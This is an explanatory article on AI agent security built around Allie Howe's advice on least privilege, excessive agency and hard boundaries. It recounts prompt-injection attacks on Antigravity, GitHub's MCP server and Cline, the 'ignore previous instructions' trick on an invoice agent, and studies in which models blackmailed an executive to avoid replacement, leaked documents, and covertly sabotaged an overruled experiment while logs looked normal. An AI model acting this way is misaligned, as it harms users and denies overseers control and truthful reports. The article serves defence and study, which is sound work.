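# Allie Howe on excessive agency, least privilege and tool misuse in AI agents

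## Who is Allie Howe, and what does it mean for an AI agent to have too much power?

Allie Howe is an AI security engineer, the host of the podcast *Insecure Agents*, and a contributor to OWASP's guidance on AI agents. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) is a nonprofit foundation best known for its "top ten" lists of software security risks. An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out with software tools, such as reading mail, querying a database or running code. Howe argues that an agent's security depends mostly on which systems it can reach and what it may do there, and that builders should not count on the model always behaving well. Her position builds on least privilege, the old computer security rule that a person or program should get only the access the task requires.

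### Career and commercial ties

Howe started in software engineering and later oversaw security at a startup from its founding to its acquisition, by her own account on Zenity's *Allie Howe* page. She then founded Growth Cyber, which helps startups building with AI handle security and compliance. AI Engineer's conference profile, *Allie Howe*, lists a master's degree in cybersecurity and describes her role at Growth Cyber as virtual chief information security officer, an outside adviser who does the work of a head of security. In early 2025 she and Kyle Bhiro launched *Insecure Agents*, whose guests have included Dick Hardt, the author of the OAuth standard for granting programs access to accounts, and Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook.

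Howe works with OWASP through its Agentic Security Initiative, which writes the foundation's guidance on agents. Her conference slides, *Agentic Threats* (Howe, 2025), give her title there as lead for developer engagement. *Agentic Security*, by the initiative's co-lead John Sotiropoulos (2026), lists her among the nine members of the initiative's core team. She and Helen Oakley also created FinBot, a mock financial-services application in which players practise manipulating an agent's goals.

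In June 2026 Howe joined Keycard, a company that sells identity and access control for agents. *Keycard x Insecure Agents*, by Keycard's Ian Livingstone, announced that the company would sponsor the podcast and that Howe would keep building its audience and events. AI Engineer calls her a security engineer at Keycard, while AI Council's *Allie Howe* page places her on its go-to-market team, which works on winning customers. Howe has also disclosed that she collaborated on SAIL, an AI security framework from the vendor Pillar Security. Before Keycard, she was building a product for reviewing the architecture of AI applications. She therefore has a commercial interest in several of the remedies she recommends, but her advice to scope agents narrowly did not come from her job at Keycard, because she was already giving it before the company hired her.

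### What goes wrong in an email assistant

An email assistant might have only one task, summarising incoming mail. Its developer wraps a language model in a program and supplies a list of tools, which are functions or services the agent can call. One tool might list new messages and another might open one. When the user asks for a summary, the model requests a tool call, since it has no direct access to the mailbox. The program makes the call using a credential for the mail service and adds the result to the text the model works from. This repeats until the model writes the summary.

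Instead of writing those tools, the developer can connect a ready-made MCP server for email in minutes. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The one for email may well include functions for sending and deleting messages, whether or not the assistant needs them.

The assistant also reads mail from strangers, which reaches the model as text in the same stream as the user's request. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it to the model, and indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* uses this assistant as its example. A malicious email gets the agent to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need a password because the assistant already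 has a working credential.

OWASP calls the underlying weakness excessive agency. Its definition covers damaging actions that result from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever the cause. Prompt injection is one cause, but a badly written prompt or a model that invents facts can do the same harm without an attacker. For instance, the assistant might delete a folder of invoices that it has mistaken for spam. OWASP traces excessive agency to three root causes, and the mail assistant can have all of them at once.

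**Excessive functionality** means that an agent's tools can do more than its task requires. The assistant needs to read mail, but the developer has connected a package that can also send it. OWASP gives two other common forms: a tool that developers tried out, replaced and forgot to disconnect, and an open-ended tool, such as one that can run any operating-system command when the task is only to write a file. The fix for the assistant is a tool that can only read mail.

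**Excessive permissions** come from the credential the agent uses. The assistant might log in with full control of the user's mailbox or, worse, with an administrator's account that can open every employee's mailbox. OWASP recommends connecting through OAuth with read-only access, so that the mail service rejects any request to send, even if the agent still has a sending tool. This is more reliable than only removing the tool, because the credential would still block sending if an update to the MCP server restored that function. More generally, OWASP advises that the systems receiving an agent's requests check each one against policy, rather than relying on the model to decide what it may do.

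**Excessive autonomy** means that the agent can take a consequential step without anyone confirming it. An assistant whose job includes answering mail needs both the sending function and permission to use it, so the suitable fix is to have the assistant draft messages and the user review each one and press "send". In the first edition of OWASP's list, *LLM08* recommended that a human approve all actions, but the 2025 entry recommends approval only for high-impact ones. The newer advice requires less of the user's attention but leaves the developer to decide which actions count as high-impact.

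In OWASP's scenario, any one of these fixes would have stopped the assistant from forwarding the mail, but the malicious message would still have reached the model. A read-only assistant could still give its user a false summary. If it also had a tool for fetching web pages, an attacker might get private text out by having the agent put it into a web address. OWASP notes that logging and rate limits can reduce the damage but do not prevent it.

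Developers seldom set out to build an agent with too much power. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes excessive agency as the gap between what a system was meant to do and what it is allowed to do. It traces that gap mostly to prototyping, when developers grant broad permissions for convenience and never withdraw them.

### OWASP's two lists

Excessive agency is one of the risks in OWASP's Top 10 for large language model (LLM) applications, a list first published in 2023. It ranked eighth in that edition and sixth in the 2025 edition. In the 2026 edition, published in August, it ranks third, behind prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the agent-security company Zenity, gives the same rank in a comment in OWASP's press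 release (2026).

Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in the release that the 2026 edition tested the community's judgment against thousands of real incidents. Bargury added that excessive agency is the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record match most clearly. Bargury's company sells protection against this kind of failure, which is a reason to treat the emphasis, though not the rank, with some caution. The climb from eighth to third shows that OWASP's contributors now give the problem higher priority relative to the other nine risks, but it doesn't measure how much more often agents do harm.

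Howe helped write a different list, the December 2025 Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, saying that the project had already covered excessive agency but wanted to go deeper into agent security. OWASP (2025) counts more than 100 contributors, so an outsider cannot credit Howe with any particular entry. None of the ten entries is called excessive agency, but much of what that older term covers falls under two of them.

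The first is tool misuse and exploitation. Chris Hughes, who sat on the list's review board, quotes the definition in Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, in which the agent stays within its authorised privileges but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a tool that accepts plain-language requests, such as a request to clean out old items and provide a summary. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat current records as old. The agent deletes them, then uses an email tool to send the summary and the affected data to an outside address, although each call on its own is within the rules.

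The other entry, identity and privilege abuse, covers authority that passes to a person or program that should not have it. In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, the code-hosting service. While handing over a task, it leaks the token to a second agent that should have had few rights. An attacker then sends the second agent a request, and the agent uses the token to make a private repository public. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, meaning one that uses its authority on behalf of the wrong party.

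Least privilege helps with both problems. Short-lived credentials that cover a single task would leave the second agent in the GitHub example with little to inherit. Tool misuse is harder to eliminate because, by definition, it happens within the permissions the agent legitimately has. A mail assistant that answers customers must be able to send mail, so it can also send the wrong reply. In practice, the two categories also overlap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which applies OWASP's agentic categories to 451 records, allows several labels per record. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes over-privilege among the causes of tool misuse, which brings that entry close to excessive agency.

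For tool misuse, OWASP recommends least privilege, which limits what an agent can reach, and "least agency", which limits how much it may decide and do by itself. The customer-mail assistant could have exactly the right permissions and still have too much agency if it sent refunds and apologies overnight without anyone reviewing them. Least agency in effect turns the remedy for what the older list calls excessive autonomy into a design rule.

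### The New York hackathon

Howe's best-known evidence that builders get these things wrong comes from a hackathon she helped OWASP organise in New York on 1 April 2025. The organisers invited participants to build insecure agents, "knowingly or unknowingly". The participants ranged from students to senior technical architects, and they had two hours. Two of the supporting companies, Pensar and SplxAI, then scanned the agents for vulnerabilities. In her recap for OWASP (2025), Howe wrote that perhaps the top finding was that "it is incredibly easy to write an insecure agent". She repeated the point a month later in *GenAI agents are so hot right now* (Howe, 2025).

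This is suggestive evidence at most, because people asked to build something insecure will tend to succeed, and the recap doesn't include the number of agents or the share that had each flaw. Its examples are more useful than its headline. One group of agents searched the web for clinical trials and matched them to patients in a local database. These agents would also have changed a patient's record if a user asked, although matching patients to trials doesn't require that power. Another agent had a tool that used a language model to rewrite a database query and then ran the new query without checking it. A third agent, which summarised text, kept all users' past conversations in one shared store, so a user who guessed another person's ID could plant false material in that person's history.

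Howe filed the clinical-trials case under "intent breaking and goal manipulation", a heading from an earlier OWASP guide, and blamed the prompt, which the code neither validated nor sanitised. The same case looks like a permissions problem under OWASP's account of excessive agency. It closely resembles one of OWASP's examples, in which a tool meant only to read data connects to a database through an account that can also change and delete records. Checking the prompt might catch a request to edit a patient's record, but a read-only database account would make the edit impossible however the user phrased the request.

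Howe does not use the term "excessive agency" in the recap or in her 2025 slides, which show an invoice-approving agent that she talked into exceeding its $20,000 limit. She attributes that failure to prompt injection, leakage of the agent's instructions and goal manipulation. She cites the first two by their numbers on the LLM list but does not cite number six, excessive agency. In her main article, on agent architecture, from the winter of 2026, she writes instead of agents "properly scoped" to their task. Reading her as a critic of excessive agency is therefore an interpretation, but a well-supported one, because her remedies match OWASP's. She advises builders to remove tools they do not plan to use from an MCP server, which addresses excess functionality. For an agent with access to an executive's inbox, she suggests either read-only access or human approval before it sends anything.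 OWASP prescribes the same fixes for excess permissions and excess autonomy in its mail assistant example.

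## Which agent failures does Howe blame on loose permissions?

Howe defines an agent's architecture as what the agent connects to (data sources, other agents, MCP servers), where inference happens, and how the builder has scoped the agent to its task. Inference, or running the model, may happen on a vendor's computers or the customer's own. In her main article she advises builders to review the architecture "early and often". She expects agents to keep gaining connections, and each new one can bring in hostile text or carry data out.

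Where the model runs matters mainly for confidentiality. For health or financial data, Howe suggests running the model privately, or at least signing a contract that lets the vendor use the data only to provide its service. Neither step limits what the agent can do, since a hospital could run its own model and still let it overwrite patient records. Howe's three main cases instead concern the agent's connections and the scope of its permissions.

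Many security frameworks, including the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, start with a risk assessment or an architecture review. Howe warns that a team without AI security expertise will do this poorly and miss risks it could have fixed. She then lists three exploits that she calls real and says a review "might have prevented", but none of them had a victim. Security researchers staged two to expose a weakness, and the third took place in a simulation.

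### Google's Antigravity

Google released Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, in November 2025. About a week later, Johann Rehberger, who runs the security blog Embrace The Red, described five of the editor's weaknesses in *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. Howe cites the one involving the agent's tool for running terminal commands. By default, the model decided whether a command was safe enough to run without asking the user. Rehberger planted instructions in a source code file, and when the agent read the file, it downloaded a script from the internet and ran it. An attacker who can do that can take over the developer's machine. Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would normally refuse to load a remote script, but Rehberger used a few tricks to get past both models' refusals.

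Howe recommends requiring human approval by default before the agent runs arbitrary commands. That would have stopped the attack if the developer had read the request and seen the danger, which people don't always do. Rehberger also recommended manual approval, except for a short list of trusted commands.

Requiring approval only for terminal commands would not have fixed the other problems he found. Without using the terminal, the agent could read a file of passwords and keys with one tool and send the contents to an attacker's server with another that fetched web pages. It could also call any tool on a connected MCP server, and Antigravity had no approval step for those calls.

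A later flaw bypassed Antigravity's highest security setting, which restricted network access and ran commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* covered it in April 2026. The flaw came from a file-search tool that did not properly check its input, according to *Google fixes critical prompt injection flaw in “Antigravity”*, a notice on an Azerbaijani government site. Google has since patched it. A review of only the terminal tool would have missed this flaw, so reviewers need to check whether any tool, even one for finding files, can end up running code.

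### Anthropic's blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an agent overseeing email at a fictional company, and could read the company's mail and send messages without approval. Alex learned from the mail that an executive named Kyle was about to replace it and was having an affair. Some versions also gave Alex a goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked like Alex's only option. The emails implied, for example, that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind.

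When Alex faced both the threat of replacement and the clash of goals, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed someone in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Llama 4 Maverick never did with that prompt. With the threat alone, Opus 4's rate was still 86%, but GPT-4.1's fell to about zero. With neither the threat nor the clash, no model blackmailed anyone. When the researchers told Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, it still resorted to blackmail in 37% of runs, down from 96%.

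Howe blames the blackmail on an agent that "hadn't been properly scoped", which is misleading. Anthropic deliberately granted the mail access to see what models would do with it, and it knew of no such blackmail in real use. The results show what harm broad mail access makes possible, but they are not evidence that anyone had deployed an agent carelessly.

The read-only inbox access Howe suggests would have stopped Alex from emailing the threat to Kyle. It would also have stopped the leaks in a companion scenario, in which every model at least sometimes sent confidential documents to a supposed rival company. If an agent's job includes sending email, the builder must instead require human approval, which Howe also suggests, or limit the recipients. Allowing only internal addresses would have stopped the leaks but not the blackmail, since Kyle worked for the company.

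According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail on the original test. Anthropic cautions that training on close copies of a test can improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent failures, found in simulations with models from six developers. (Aengus Lynch had discussed the original study on Howe's podcast.) In one scenario, the model worked as a research agent at an AI company, and the project lead overruled its objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised step once. The other ten models never hid one in 200 runs, though all ten sometimes blocked or altered the work openly. Because the researchers searched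 for scenarios that would produce failures, these rates don't predict how often deployed agents misbehave.

This scenario fits Howe's argument about scope better than the blackmail case does. After the agent objected, the project lead revoked its permission to post in a discussion channel but left it able to write files that the experiment would load without checking. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Gemini used that access to disable the experiment while the logs showed it working normally.

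### GitHub's MCP server and the lethal trifecta

Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public GitHub repository. In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Invariant Labs showed how a stranger could use an issue to reach a user's private repositories. The researchers connected Claude 4 Opus to a test account through GitHub's MCP server and planted an issue containing instructions for the agent. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the planted one, gathered information from private repositories and put it in a public pull request (a proposed change to the code). The leaked details included the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

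Howe recounts this as something that happened in May 2025, without mentioning that it was a demonstration on test repositories. Invariant Labs stressed that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server, because the server's code had no bug. The agent had used access that the user had given it. Claude Desktop, the app in the demonstration, asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but many choose "Always Allow".

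Howe considers the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" one of the best ways to evaluate an architecture. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. In the GitHub case, the private repositories held the data, the stranger's issue was the untrusted content, and the public pull request carried the data out. Willison noted that a single MCP server had supplied all three. Removing any one of them would have prevented the theft.

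Howe recommends keeping the three apart by cleaning untrusted text, putting permission boundaries around private data, and using separate models for untrusted content and private data. Cleaning the text is the least dependable of these. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) added a filter that strips invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues, but it would not remove instructions written in plain, visible English.

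A permission boundary would have stopped the leak. Invariant Labs suggests limiting the agent to one repository per session, so that after reading the malicious issue it could not open a private repository. The company sells software that enforces this rule, but a credential valid only for the public repository would also have worked here.

GitHub also introduced a lockdown mode, which removes much of the untrusted content by hiding issues and comments written by people who lack permission to change the repository's code. GitHub's documentation mentions issue sorting as one workflow that an attacker might otherwise hijack, but an agent used only to sort bug reports from the public would have few left to sort in this mode.

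In a later post, collected in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison judged that the outbound channel is usually the easiest of the three to remove without making an agent much less useful. Even a restricted channel can leak data through a small gap. Anthropic had restricted the web addresses that Claude's page-fetching tool could open, but the tool could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had used such links to make Claude spell out a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then closed the gap.

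The trifecta is a test for data theft and doesn't cover every harm an agent can cause. An agent can delete a database without any way to communicate externally, and Alex blackmailed Kyle with no attacker involved.

### Twelve tools for a three-tool job

Suppose a software company has an agent that sorts new issues from its public repository into queues in an internal tracker. The agent needs three tools, which let it list issues, read an issue and assign it to a queue. Its developer has connected MCP servers that offer nine more: listing repositories, reading files, searching code, posting comments, editing files, opening pull requests, merging them, deleting branches and running shell commands. The agent's GitHub credential can read and change every repository the company owns.

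| Change, made on its own | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the nine unneeded tools | Reading private code, opening public pull requests, running commands | Reading issues in private repositories, such as reports of unfixed security holes |
| Limit the credential to the public repository | Using it to read or change any private repository | Vandalising the public code; running commands |
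| Deny writes to the public repository | Publishing stolen data there or altering its code | Reading private data and sending it out with a shell command |

With all three changes, the agent could not repeat the leak from the GitHub demonstration. A hostile issue could still trick it into sorting issues incorrectly, perhaps marking a report of a serious security hole as spam.

In February 2026 an attacker did real damage through an agent with much the same job. Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, used it to sort issues on its repository. Willison explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that Cline's settings let the agent run shell commands and write files whenever any user opened an issue. The security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed the flaw on 9 February. Eight days later, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an unknown attacker used it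 to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. For eight hours, every developer who updated the program also got another AI agent, OpenClaw, installed on their machine. The attack also exploited other weaknesses, including how Cline handled credentials, but it started with an issue sorter that had far more permissions than sorting requires. The attack is stronger evidence for Howe's argument than any of her own three cases.

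Shell access is especially risky because it can bypass the limits on other tools. In another demonstration against Antigravity, by the security firm PromptArmor, the editor's file tools blocked access to a protected credentials file. Willison recounts that the model then found it could read the file with a terminal command.

Until December 2025, users of GitHub's MCP server had to enable tools in groups, so someone who needed only two could end up loading 27. GitHub now lets users choose individual tools, and promotes this partly as a way to save money and time. Loading three to ten popular tools instead of the default groups cuts the space tools take up in the model's context window by about 60 to 90%.

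Leaving all the tools in place and trusting the model to pick the weakest suitable one is less reliable. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examines agents that choose unnecessarily powerful tools, and proposes training them to treat extra privilege as a last resort. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) instead proposes software that shows the model only the tools a task requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that automating this choice is difficult because a language model, unlike an ordinary program, can perform so many functions that nobody can list its needs in advance. An agent that works by clicking around a browser or phone has no neat list of tools to trim.

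### Misusing a tool the task requires

The main objection to relying on least privilege is that an agent can do harm with the tools it needs. Zenity gives the example of a personnel agent with read access to an employee database. After a prompt injection, the agent looks up employees unrelated to its task, one at a time, and no access rule stops it. The example doesn't prove the objection, because a permission limited to the employees in the current task would block those lookups. Zenity itself recommends adjusting access to the task in this way.

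The most extreme scenario in Anthropic's 2025 study is harder to address by limiting permissions. The agent could cancel emergency alerts, and most of the models tested were willing to cancel a real one and leave an executive to die. Anthropic calls the setup extremely contrived. Removing tools would not have helped, because the agent needed to be able to cancel alerts during drills and false alarms, even though doing so in a real emergency could be lethal.

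Attackers have often found it easy to turn an agent's permitted tools against its user. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports 500 attacks on each of four models in each of two setups. More than 90% succeeded against GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash when the agents worked step by step without planning ahead. Some newer models resist attacks far better. Willison cites a July 2026 test in which all 720 injection attempts against three Claude models failed, although he wants more independent confirmation.

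Howe has taught this problem through agents that handle money. Her FinBot project with Helen Oakley is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players earn "flags" for successful attacks. OWASP's *FinBot Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF) Application* compares it to Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop used to train security engineers. FinBot's early challenges centred on goal manipulation, which means getting an agent to pursue the wrong goal or prioritise its goals wrongly. The full platform was live by late April 2026, according to OWASP's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026).

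FinBot inspired the invoice agent in Howe's slides. The agent must be able to approve invoices, so its builder cannot take that tool away. Howe first submitted an invoice $1,000 over the agent's limit, and it refused, even when she argued. She then asked how it made decisions and learned that it had a goal of working quickly. When she stressed that her invoice was urgent, the agent approved it. It then refused an invoice $1,500 over the limit until she reminded it of the one it had just approved.

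Howe presents that last step as memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in what an agent stores and later recalls. She says in her main article that it created a persistent vulnerability. The slides clearly show that one bad approval can serve as a precedent for the next. They are weaker evidence that the effect lasts, because Howe supplied the reminder herself.

An earlier attempt had mixed results. It took place on *Agent Memory, LongMemEval, Goal Manipulation, Memory Poisoning, and all the AI News* (2025), a livestream by Mastra, which makes the software Howe used to build the agent. At a viewer's suggestion, the agent was told to ignore its previous instructions, and it approved an invoice it should have refused. When Howe later cited a past approval as a precedent, the agent recognised that approval as an error and refused to follow it. One host concluded that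 they had achieved prompt injection but "maybe not quite memory poisoning". The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model, so even the successful part is weak evidence about stronger ones. On the show, Howe also used the term "excessive agency" for agents that let one user reach another user's data.

Outside such demonstrations, Microsoft (2026) found numerous attempts by companies on the public web to plant lasting instructions in people's AI assistants. In its example, a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog. The button also sends the assistant a hidden instruction to remember one cloud provider as the best choice for businesses. Weeks later, when the finance chief has forgotten the click, the assistant recommends that provider.

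A narrower approval tool, one that itself rejected any amount above $20,000, would have stopped Howe's attack on the invoice agent however she manipulated the model. Howe recommends this kind of fixed check in her slides, but it would not stop a fake invoice for $15,000. To catch that, the company would have to compare the invoice with something the attacker can't change, such as its own record of what it ordered.

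## Why does Howe trust fixed limits more than AI guardrails?

The $20,000 cap in a narrower approval tool is what Howe calls a hard boundary, a limit that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs. A guardrail checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks the unwanted ones, often by using another model to evaluate them. In 2025 Howe would have paid for guardrails first, but she now treats them as one layer among several.

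### How her advice changed

In *How to Build Trustworthy AI*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair in mid-2025, Howe divided the work into three stages. While building, a team scans models for malicious code. While testing, it attacks its own application, which is called red teaming. Once the application is running, the team checks what goes into the model and what comes out, which is called runtime security. "If there was one area to invest in ..." Howe said. Her reasons were that red teaming takes time and retraining a model costs money, whereas a team can usually add a runtime check with an API call or a Python package.

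In an op-ed from late 2025, Howe told companies to start with an architecture review and then add controls at each of the same three stages. By then she was describing guardrails as something a team "might install" at deployment. In her main article, from the winter of 2026, she writes more bluntly that builders "can't slap on an LLM guardrail" and expect secure AI. She wants defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't expose everything.

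Howe reordered her priorities more than she reversed her position. In the talk, she was choosing among scanning, red teaming and runtime checks, and did not weigh any of them against cutting an agent's permissions. She still gives guardrails a role in the later article. Her examples also changed. The talk opened with cases such as a car dealer's chatbot that offered a Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar and a Darth Vader voice character in the game *Fortnite* that made racist remarks. Both did harm through what they said, so an output check is a natural remedy. The article is about agents that run commands, send mail and open private repositories. This difference could plausibly explain the change, though Howe doesn't give it as her reason.

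### Soft and hard boundaries

Howe takes the distinction between soft and hard boundaries from Michael Bargury of Zenity. In Zenity Labs' *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*, Bargury describes soft boundaries as the result of "training AI real hard not to violate control flow" and hoping that it works. Written instructions to the model and guardrails that use a model to spot attacks are also soft boundaries. A hard boundary is software that leaves no route from one point to another. For example, Salesforce's Einstein assistant fetched customer records and displayed them in a fixed panel without passing them to the language model, so the model could not follow instructions hidden in a record.

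Bargury expects attackers to get past both hard and soft boundaries. They get past a hard boundary through a software bug, which an engineer can fix. There is no equivalent fix for a soft boundary, because the model's behaviour is probabilistic and some input will always get through.

Howe connects this to "assume breach", an older security principle of designing a system as though an attacker has already got into part of it. For an agent, the builder assumes that the model will one day follow a hostile instruction and asks what it could do next. Howe credits Bargury and Johann Rehberger with urging this approach. She also quotes podcast guest Aaron Stanley, the security chief at dbt Labs, who warned that an agent can go wrong even if its developers build it perfectly.

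Her examples of hard boundaries block quite different things, and most have a price:

- **Shutting off memory when untrusted content arrives** keeps a web page from planting an instruction that resurfaces weeks later. The agent also loses anything useful it would have remembered from that session.
- **Not letting one tool's output trigger another tool** stops a malicious email from setting off a "send" command. Applied strictly, the rule would also disable an agent that sorts bug reports, since it must read a report before assigning it.
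- **Pinning an MCP server to one version** prevents an update from slipping in new or altered tools, but it also delays security fixes.
- **Respecting CORS** means obeying cross-origin resource sharing, the web standard by which a site tells browsers which other sites' scripts may read its responses. This can keep a script on one site from reading a user's data on another. It is weaker against data theft by an agent, because browsers often send a request even when they won't let the script read the reply.

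Howe also lists user approval, sandboxes with short-term credentials, and access that expires and depends on context. User approval fits the definition awkwardly. Software can prevent the model from skipping the step, but a person still makes the decision, and Howe warns that people get tired and approve things they shouldn't.

### A blocked prompt and a read-only database

Howe's demonstration in the 2025 talk is a good test of the distinction. Her agents, like the clinical-trial agents from the New York hackathon, matched patients in a database to studies on the web. Hers dealt with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. The agents were not supposed to change records or answer questions about individual patients. Howe asked the system to change one patient's forced vital capacity (FVC) to 50%. FVC is the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath,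 given here as a percentage of the expected value. Trials can use it to decide who may enrol, so a false figure could place a patient in an unsuitable trial or exclude them from a suitable one.

Pillar, a commercial runtime-security product, blocked the request because Howe had configured it to restrict that topic and related keywords. Such a rule depends on wording, so it would have to recognise that "record today's breathing test as 50" asks for the same change. The builder would also have to apply the rule to the web pages the agents read, since those could also contain instructions. A check on incoming requests would still miss an edit the model made by mistake after an innocent question.

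A read-only database account would have protected the hackathon agents' records, and it would work here too. The model might still write a command setting the patient's FVC to 50, but the database would reject the command, whether it resulted from a user's request, a web page or the model's own mistake. The agents could still misreport the FVC in an answer, but the record would stay correct.

Howe did not show such an account, or what would have happened if the request had got past Pillar. AI Engineer's written summary of the talk likewise calls the result a prompt block, not a "database authorization guarantee". By the standard of her later article, she had used a soft control for a job that suits a hard one.

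### Keeping hostile text away from the tools

A read-only account won't work for an agent whose job includes writing or sending data. For such agents, Howe points to the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL, two designs that limit what untrusted text can influence.

Willison (2023) proposed the first in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between the two models.

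If the user wants a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the message, store it under a label, and have it summarized. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary under a second label, and displays it when instructed by the privileged model. The privileged model handles only the labels. A hostile email could therefore corrupt the summary, but it could not make the assistant delete anything.

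Howe describes the pattern as one model for untrusted content and another for private data. This description omits the restrictions that provide the protection, which are that the quarantined model has no tools and that its free text must not be passed to the privileged model. The two categories also overlap, since an email from a stranger can be both private and untrusted.

The pattern has a gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind identified and Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to supply the address. A hostile email could get it to return the attacker's address instead, and the assistant would send the reminder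 there. CaMeL, the DeepMind team's system, closes the gap by keeping track of where each piece of data came from:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder. It writes the program before seeing the email, so the email cannot add a step.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model to extract the address.
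3. The interpreter tags the address as derived from the email. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, these tags, called capabilities, record a value's sources and who may read it.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy, such as one that allows mail only to trusted recipients. If the address is unfamiliar, it can ask the user to approve the message.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how well CaMeL works when several agents share a job. They ran 949 attack cases against each of five models, in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks. The attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on every agent.

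The few attacks that still succeeded all relied on the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, the user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated the planted text as data. The coordinating agent then included it in a message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data through separate channels, after which no attack in the benchmark succeeded.

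On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL's protection cut the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a search result shows that the job needs an extra step, an ordinary agent can add one, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program.

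The results behind those averages varied widely by model. The success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so adding it brought no measurable gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt to a model might do better than the benchmark's attacks. They also ran CaMeL without its data policies, so they tested whether hostile text can change the plan, but not whether it can swap Bob's address for someone else's. One of the team, Ilia Shumailov, helped create CaMeL.

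Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, which makes Willison nervous after two decades of work on application security. CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it cannot naturally express a rule about the whole job. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. Their extension checks the plan against such rules before the agent calls any tool.

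### Do soft boundaries eventually fail?

Howe writes that soft boundaries "will eventually fail". She cites Antigravity, where the model approved a command that leaked secrets, and the guardrails in AgentKit, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents. In Zenity Labs' *Breaking down AgentKit's Guardrails*, researchers got personal data and abusive language past the filters by slightly changing how the text was written. They give individual examples without success rates. These show that bypasses exist, but not how often they would work. Their argument against the jailbreak guardrail, which uses a model to judge whether a message is an attack, is based on its design, and they do not demonstrate a bypass. Bargury's company, Zenity, also has a stake in the result, because it announced its own runtime protection for AgentKit after publishing research on the toolkit's weaknesses (Zenity, 2025).

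The personal-data filter complicates Howe's explanation. She calls it a soft boundary, yet Zenity Labs describes it as looking for set patterns, which ordinary deterministic software can do. It failed because it had to recognise sensitive data by its appearance. The keyword rule in the clinical-trial demonstration has the same weakness. The read-only account is stronger more because it limits an action without having to interpret any text than because it is deterministic.

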